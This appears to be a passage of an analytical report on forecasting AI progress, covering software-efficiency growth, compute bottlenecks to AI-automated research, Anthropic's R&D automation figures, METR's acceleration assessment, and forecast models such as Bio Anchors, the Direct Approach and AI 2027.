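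The acceleration that simple extrapolation failed to predict was not necessarily caused by a jump in effort. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer within the same few months. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A new method that suited programming and mathematics would produce the same pattern even if effort kept growing at the same rate.

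Chinese companies are a third case, because American export rules limit their access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which are less powerful than the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2025 the best Chinese model on the index, Alibaba's Qwen3, was 3.5 points behind the leader, or about three months at 15 points a year.

The effort view can still explain how Chinese developers make progress with fewer chips, because a smaller supply of chips can grow as fast as a larger one. In the idea-production equation, a company with a tenth of its rivals' effort eventually improves as fast as they do if its effort grows at the same rate, though it stays behind. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of leading ones, so they benefit from effort that American companies pay for.

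The gap was wider at the end of 2025. The best Chinese score had not risen noticeably since July, while Gemini 3 Pro had moved the frontier 8.7 points ahead, or about seven months. The effort view predicts this if the chip shortage had begun to matter. However, the scores have margins of error of several points, and the companies might have been between major releases. The shortage has persisted. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

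The training pauses of 2026 do not provide a clean test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks because of safety concerns, and it paused more training in September. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so even if progress stopped completely for two weeks, the score would fall only about half a point behind the trend. That is much smaller than the 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o1, which is almost three points wide. Progress would have to stop for about two and a half months, or run at half speed for five, to fall three points behind. A pause in training also leaves researchers free to work on other things, and models released soon afterwards may have finished training before the pause began.

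Forecasters could learn more by comparing companies over several years. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If that spending measured research effort and r were 1, then under the effort view each company's software efficiency would grow at the same rate as its spending. But much of the spending pays for serving customers, the companies copy one another's methods, and outsiders cannot measure either company's software efficiency.

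### Experiments that researchers could run

Because these records are hard to interpret, Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers should create the variation themselves. They propose, among other experiments, to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improves the software.

Suppose 40 researchers each have three months to reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a fixed loss, and a lottery gives half of them four times as much experiment compute as the rest. If the typical saving is twofold with the smaller budget and fourfold with the larger one, then four times the compute has produced twice as many doublings in efficiency. The exponent λ for compute is then 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. If both groups do equally well, compute did not limit them. The lottery rules out reverse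 causation, because nobody receives more compute for having done well.

The result would help forecasters, who currently have to assume how far researchers' insight can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, for example, leaves research staff out of its model, partly to keep it simple. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of this.

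A three-month trial would not show how much harder further gains become, because that takes years of progress to observe. It also would not test the weak claim, because it could show that less compute slows research but not whether investors would respond to the slowdown by providing more compute.

Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments on how much of the software gain comes from data, and on whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones. A full test of the second question at the frontier requires as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much. As an alternative that needs less compute, they suggest checking whether advances come mainly from companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

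Researchers have since done some of this on small models. Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and text collections addresses the question about data, and the MIT experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* address the question about scale. Nobody appears to have published the randomised test of compute budgets.

The closest result comes from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which gave coding agents a compute budget and recorded how much of it they used. Among runs with the same agent and model, those that used more of the budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But the agents chose how much to use, and some may have used more because their search was already going well. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of their counted experiments by choosing methods that needed less compute. Only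 a test that assigns budgets at random could show whether more compute would have raised their scores.

### Can extrapolation work if effort is the cause?

A forecaster who holds the weak claim can accept that effort causes progress and still extrapolate progress from the date alone. Forecasting effort separately adds work and another source of error, and may not make the forecast more accurate.

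The results of Nagy and colleagues are the best support for this position. Forecasts from Moore's law were almost as accurate as those from Wright's law, even though the Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures. A forecaster who had to guess production could easily lose that small advantage. Production also grew steadily across many industries, which suggests that regular growth in effort is common outside computing too.

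Forecasts based on the date alone are useful but rough. Nagy and colleagues used solar power costs from 1977 to 2009 to predict a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the 2020 range is four times the bottom, which may be good enough for planning, but the 2030 range is much less helpful because its top is almost 30 times its bottom.

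This defence assumes that effort can keep growing. OpenAI's research effort has grown about threefold a year, which no company can sustain for long, and the 62 technologies include few examples of what happens after such growth ends. The wartime data don't help here, because the government ordered weapons whether or not they were getting cheaper. Testing the weak claim requires a case in which customers still want better AI and investors will pay for it, but developers can't get enough chips or electricity to expand their research. Chinese developers may already be in that position, but their progress is less informative because they can learn so much from their American competitors.

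## Can AI systems do the research that sustains the trend?

No company can keep tripling its research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips, but AI systems could supply part of that effort. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, and as its software improves, each copy needs less compute to run or gets better at research. Research effort would then grow along with software efficiency, and the trend could continue without more human researchers. Progress could also be faster or slower than the trend, depending on how much extra research each software gain makes possible.

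### When does one gain lead to a larger one?

In the idea-production equation, the growth rate of software efficiency S rises with research effort, to the power λ, and falls as S itself rises, to the power δ. Suppose that nothing else changes and that every doubling of S leads to m doublings of research effort. Effort is then proportional to S^m, so

growth rate of S = n × S^(λm − δ)

where n is the growth rate at the start, when S is 1. Growth speeds up if λm is greater than δ. Dividing both by δ gives the condition

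r × m > 1

where r = λ/δ, the returns to research effort.

If λ and m are both 1 and δ is 0.5, r is 2 and the condition holds. With these values, if AI systems take over all AI research when software efficiency is doubling every year, the next three doublings take about 10, 7 and 5 months. According to the equation, efficiency becomes infinite within three years, so some limit that the equation leaves out has to end the acceleration.

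If δ is 1.5, r is 0.67 and the next three doublings take about 14, 20 and 29 months. AI systems do all the research in this case too, but the research gets harder faster than they improve. They still help a great deal. With constant effort, the second doubling would take five years instead of 20 months.

The estimates of r for OpenAI run from 0.6 to 3.4, which includes both cases.

### What if researchers run short of compute?

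Setting m to 1 assumes that research needs only labour, but AI developers spend more on research compute than on salaries. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same chips might have a long queue of experiments and few results. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could accelerate its own progress without more hardware.

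How serious the problem is depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, for example through more careful planning of each experiment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) in a common formula for combining labour L and experiment compute E:

W = (0.33 × L^ρ + 0.67 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights here are the ones Ho and Whitfill used. The table shows how research effort W changes if AI labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays the same.

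| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ×120 | None |
| 1 | ×10 | None |
| 0.83 | ×4.1 | ×7.4 |
| 0.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |

If the elasticity is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling and m falls towards zero, so an acceleration could begin and then stop. Elasticities of 0.83 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in real data, but only 0.83 implies a ceiling. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their findings as inconclusive.

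Even if the elasticity is 1, scarce compute makes the condition harder to meet, because each doubling of labour adds only a third of a doubling of effort. For every doubling of software efficiency, AI labour would have to double about 3.2 times if r is 0.95, or 1.5 times if r is 2. Such growth is possible in principle, because better software can make AI researchers more skilled and also reduce the compute needed to run them, but nobody knows how large the combined effect is.

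Davidson does not consider the objection decisive. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a runaway acceleration in software, without any extra chips, has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Both figures are judgements that depend on the same unknown elasticity.

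Better software is one reason for optimism, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given quality. Barnett's study of past inventions also supports this optimism. But small tests would miss scale-dependent gains, which made up most of the past progress in the MIT experiments.

### How strong is the feedback today?

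Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors tried to calculate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In what they call the core feedback loop, better software makes models more capable, and more capable models find further software improvements. In economic loops, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. The weak claim relies on these economic loops, which Cunningham and his co-authors expect to be slower and leave out of the calculation.

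The calculation splits m into two parts: how much capability a software gain adds, and how much research effort that capability adds. The economists measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 2.7-fold increase in software efficiency (one unit of the natural logarithm) is worth about 6.5 points. They set r to 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The condition becomes

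1 × 6.5 × (increase in effort per point) > 1

so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

To estimate the actual increase, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as productively with Claude. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives

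ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent per point. The economists conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, by which they mean one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

The 15 percent threshold depends on the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point would exceed it. But 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and his co-authors think the staff overestimated their gains, and they note that productivity at human tasks is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.33 in that effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point, which is below both thresholds.

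But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, the current return would be 17 percent per point before any adjustment for compute. The feedback shows signs of getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Claude's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

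They also describe how an acceleration could fade. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI systems can improve only one of them, even cutting that one's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. METR found a similar pattern when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about where the limit is, and newer models may get further.

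### What the companies measure

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes AL4 as AI "leading" the work.

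Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*), Anthropic calculated these figures by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorting them into several hundred categories and having Claude investigate how each kind of work was done. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels, so errors that the model tends to make about its own role could affect the whole index.

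The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the work that people still do would limit the speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

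OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its target of having an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This would be a model that can advance work on deep learning and on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The target doesn't show how much research OpenAI's models do today.

### Is research actually speeding up?

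Anthropic's own estimates put its acceleration at less than a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites figures of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times the earlier pace from the system cards, or safety reports, of two recent models.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this share is also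 very uncertain, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

This is larger than some observers expected. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had thought that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

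Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That could be consistent with progress only doubling, because with a labour weight of 0.33 and no extra compute, 12 times the labour gives only 2.3 times the research effort. If software progress speeds up in proportion, and software accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in capability, overall progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. The match is partly luck, because the staff were guessing about the newest model, while METR's figure covers a whole year. The calculation still shows that very large productivity gains can produce only a modest acceleration when compute is scarce.

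METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, but readers cannot examine its reasons because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what caused the speedup could help others go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

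Tests of AI systems working alone have given mixed results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a study by Trehan and Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both research judgement and execution. It also cites a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's. In the developers' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. These problems differ from training a real language model. Still, the weaknesses fit METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

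A doubled pace can also come from greater spending on AI labour. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that rate would come to $150,000 per researcher. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but running agents also uses compute. If Anthropic's use of agents grew as quickly as OpenAI's, some of the acceleration came from a rise in spending that cannot continue at that rate. To show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would need to see progress keep speeding up after compute for agents and experiments stopped growing.

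## How do AI forecasts build in efficiency gains?

Researchers cannot yet say how much effort the next doubling of software efficiency will take, but forecasters have to assume something about it. Some extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do without modeling its causes. Others extend trends in spending, chip performance and software efficiency, then calculate when developers will have enough effective compute. The most elaborate forecasts model the research that produces the efficiency gains, so the progress they project depends on the amount of research effort.

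### Extending what AI systems can do

A forecaster needs only a starting value and a doubling time to extend METR's time horizon. The doubling time depends on which years the fit covers. METR found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland settled on 4 and 4.5 months.

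The choice of doubling time matters even over one year. METR measured a horizon of about one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. The table shows what each doubling time would have predicted for February 2026, and how long it would take at that rate to reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon, February 2026 | Time from 12 hours to 167 hours |
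|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | ×3.3 | 3.3 hours | 27 months |
| 4.5 months | ×6.3 | 6.3 hours | 17 months |
| 4 months | ×8 | 8 hours | 15 months |
| 89 days | ×17 | 17 hours | 11 months |

Extrapolating from the longest record gave the worst forecast, too low by a factor of almost four. The 89-day rate came closer, but METR calculated it after most of that year had passed, so this is not a fair test of it. Extrapolation also requires judgement, because forecasters have to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 will last.

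*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a member of METR, projected that AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 at the recent pace of progress, or by the end of 2029 at the long-run pace. Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent delays the first date by a few months and the second by about a year. The post advises against extending either trend much further, because AI may by then be speeding up its own development and growth in compute might slow around 2030. METR's tasks are also well defined and easy to score, unlike much of what people do in a month at work.

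The trend is becoming harder to check. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks cost more to build because METR needs people to complete them for comparison.

### Extending spending, chips and software

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast based on inputs, usually called "biological anchors". It estimated when developers could build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. According to the summary in *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much training compute a neural network would need to match the brain with current methods. She averaged several versions of this estimate, then extended the trends in spending, compute prices and software to find the year when developers could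 afford such a training run. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, so that a dollar would buy 32 percent more each year. This matches the trend in AI chips since the early 2010s. But she greatly underestimated progress in software. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she assumed that software efficiency would grow 30 percent a year, while later estimates found that it grew 200 percent a year, which means it tripled annually.

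She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for the compute needed to match AlexNet, a gain of 68 percent a year. She then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image-recognition test but not for a transformative system that nobody had built. She also warned that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the forecast. The retrospective argues that she should have adjusted the rate upwards instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains.

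A simplified calculation shows what this one rate does to the date. The retrospective describes the distance Cotra had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, and spending grows 40 percent a year:

1.4 (spending) × 1.32 (price-performance) × 1.3 (software) ≈ 2.4

If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches the target in 32 years, in 2052. If software efficiency instead grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 5.5-fold a year and reaches the target in 2036. At 10.7-fold a year, the retrospective's figure from Epoch AI's data, it reaches the target in 2032. The calculation ignores the spread of Cotra's estimates and any limit on spending, but it comes close to her forecast and shows that the software rate alone accounts for most of the error.

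The corrected rate is very uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic discussed in the retrospective, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single fixed values for trends like these. The forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Other critics doubted that software progress would be smooth. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no yearly percentage could represent. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questioned whether the designs of 2022 would scale to human-level AI. Lin added that nobody knows how to define a set of alternative designs that is small enough to search and contains a suitable one. If she is right, more compute would not guarantee human-level AI by any date.

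According to the retrospective, no such break had occurred by 2026, and progress had stayed measurable and fairly predictable. This supports Cotra's view, but measured efficiency could have grown steadily without steady invention if, as the MIT experiments suggest, the gains came mostly from the Transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, bases its estimate of the compute needed on a scaling law instead of the brain. As a model's loss approaches the lowest possible value, a judge needs to read more of its text to distinguish it from a human expert's. Epoch AI calculated how much compute a model would need before the judge had to read roughly a whole scientific paper. It then extended the trends in spending, hardware performance and software efficiency to estimate when developers would have that much compute.

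For software, Epoch AI started from its estimate that efficiency in computer vision grows 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), which is close to its later threefold estimate for language models. It multiplied the vision rate by a factor to account for the difference between vision and transformative AI, and set a limit on the total gain. The factor and the limit both came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. In the technical appendix, the median limit is about 160,000 times the starting efficiency, which growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach in about 13 years if it didn't slow down.

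The staff also estimated the length of text, with an 80 percent interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Their median estimate was that a human judge needs 53 times as much text as an ideal one. Epoch AI calls this ratio perhaps the most subjective parameter of all. The resulting forecast has a median of 2029 and an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2084.

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* tested an older version of the model with answers from a forecasting tournament. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs and 2065 with inputs from its superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75 percent. Either they rejected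 the method or they had not worked out what their answers implied.

Neither Cotra's forecast nor the Direct Approach can show what happens to software efficiency if research budgets stop growing. In the Direct Approach, efficiency improves at its yearly rate until it nears a limit, regardless of research spending.

### Making the gains depend on research

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model connects these trends. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three equations, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute. In the model, companies invest part of what the economy produces in computing and research. The research makes chips and software more efficient, which allows larger training runs. The resulting AI systems automate more tasks, including research.

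In Davidson's model, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work is 2045, 3.6 years after AI that could automate a fifth of it. Other accounts of the model give 2043 or about 2040. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, John Crox later put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into the model and got 2030. Davidson had explained where software progress comes from, but his forecast still depended on an estimate of how fast it was moving, and he, like Cotra, had underestimated this.

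Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also links AI to the whole economy, so that AI's output can pay for more AI. With its median settings, it projects that AI will be able to do all human work in 2034.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, software progress depends on experiment compute, coding labour and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The developers use the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They say that data support only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

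The model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that changing just one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The same question had already caused an argument about the group's earlier model. The group released that model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human programmers in 2027. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

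4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.

A physicist who writes as titotal objected that the group had given little reason to choose this curve. Titotal fitted it and another curve with the same number of parameters to METR's data. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal also found that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than its own developers believed.

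The group paid titotal $500 and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The second problem came from a programming error, and fixing it moved the central forecast about nine months later. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic had raised, and making a few smaller improvements, moved the median forecast with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

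The group kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given that curve more weight. It argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must accelerate at some point for such a system to arrive. It also argues that very long tasks mostly need the same planning skills, so a system that can handle a one-year task is close to handling a two-year one. These are reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it has begun or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before.

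Titotal argued more broadly that people should not base life decisions on models with so little support. The group replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This reply is reasonable as long as readers know how much of the model is itself based on intuition.

### New data and new guesses

In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New time horizon measurements contributed to the change. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

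In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. It also published a simple version of the coding method. A speedup of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess above 1. The simple version has three parameters, and Kokotajlo estimates that the current speedup is 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives at a speedup of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

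| Current speedup from AI | Months to a speedup of 20, if the excess doubles every 3.5 months | Months, if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

The threshold matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the central value in the full model, adds only three and a half months to Kokotajlo's estimate.

The current speedup from AI is hard to measure. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026, which is probably too high. The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. Between two of Anthropic's surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median among selected heavy users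 of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, after correcting for an unusually capable model and partly deferring to two other researchers' impressions.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three and already had a forecast in mind, so the methods are not independent checks. The forecasters acknowledge this possible bias and say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters.

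Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and leaves out the time horizon. In the notation of the idea-production equation,

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^δ

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which rises with effective compute. If f is one half, the researchers can concentrate on the other half of the tasks, which has the same effect as doubling their number. The exponents α and ζ describe how much labour and compute contribute.

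The forecast's median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032. That date depends most on δ, which describes how quickly research gets harder, and on the rate at which extra effective compute turns into automation. Kwa calls the ranges for all the parameters, including 0.3 to 1 for δ, educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. The balance between labour and compute hardly affects the date, but only because both grow quickly in the forecast.

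### What the extra parameters buy

Even the models that explain software progress take something else as given.

| Forecast | Growth taken as given | What the forecaster calculates |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The horizon itself | When it reaches a chosen length |
| Cotra, Direct Approach | Spending, price-performance, software efficiency | Effective compute |
| AI Futures Model, Kwa's model | Research staff, compute | Software efficiency, automation |
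| Full Takeoff Model | Labour supply, general productivity | Investment, chips, software, automation |

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model both represent the effort view of software, but the forecaster sets the path of compute in advance, so neither can show whether investors would keep paying for chips. Davidson's model can, though it relies on more relationships that nobody has measured well.

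A simple trend is easier to check. Each new model that METR evaluates tests the trend, and the seven-month doubling time failed such a test within a year. A detailed scenario can also be compared with events. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. But Kwa doubts that anyone can test a model of automated research on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate pause would not prove them wrong.

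For the next year or two, a range of doubling times is probably as useful as a model with 33 parameters, because inputs are unlikely to change enough for the causes of progress to matter much. Over ten years, inputs almost certainly will change that much, and extrapolating a trend over time can't account for it. An effort-based model can, and a forecaster can run it with two different budgets and compare the results. An error in today's rate of progress affects both runs and partly cancels out of the comparison, unlike an error in δ, a parameter that is hard to estimate from the years of steady growth.

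## How far would slower input growth delay the forecasts?

A forecaster who runs an effort-based model with two budgets must choose how much more slowly the second one grows. The two main reasons to expect a slowdown are that larger expansions of computing capacity take longer to build and that AI developers plan to spend more on these expansions than their customers currently pay.

### Longer waits for larger projects

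Lead time is the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how it lengthens as a developer invests more in compute:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
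| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Because nobody knows what such an expansion would earn, Epoch AI expects them to expand in smaller steps and check the results of each step before paying for the next. Longer lead times then slow growth, and Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

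The delay is so long because the waits add up. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months. If each step has to wait for the last, the first takes 1.3 years instead of one, the second takes 1.7 years, and all five take ten years instead of five. Epoch AI concedes that a tenfold increase might add only four months rather than a year, which would reduce the total delay to less than two years.

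Some developers have also built faster than usual. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take up to two years. A developer whose total capacity grows slowly can also keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

By 2026 the slowdown had not appeared, and OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year. Developers have responded to long lead times by ordering earlier. In its IPO filing, Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company can avoid waiting at each step by ordering its next data centre before the last one has earned anything, but it takes a larger risk.

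### How much do developers plan to spend?

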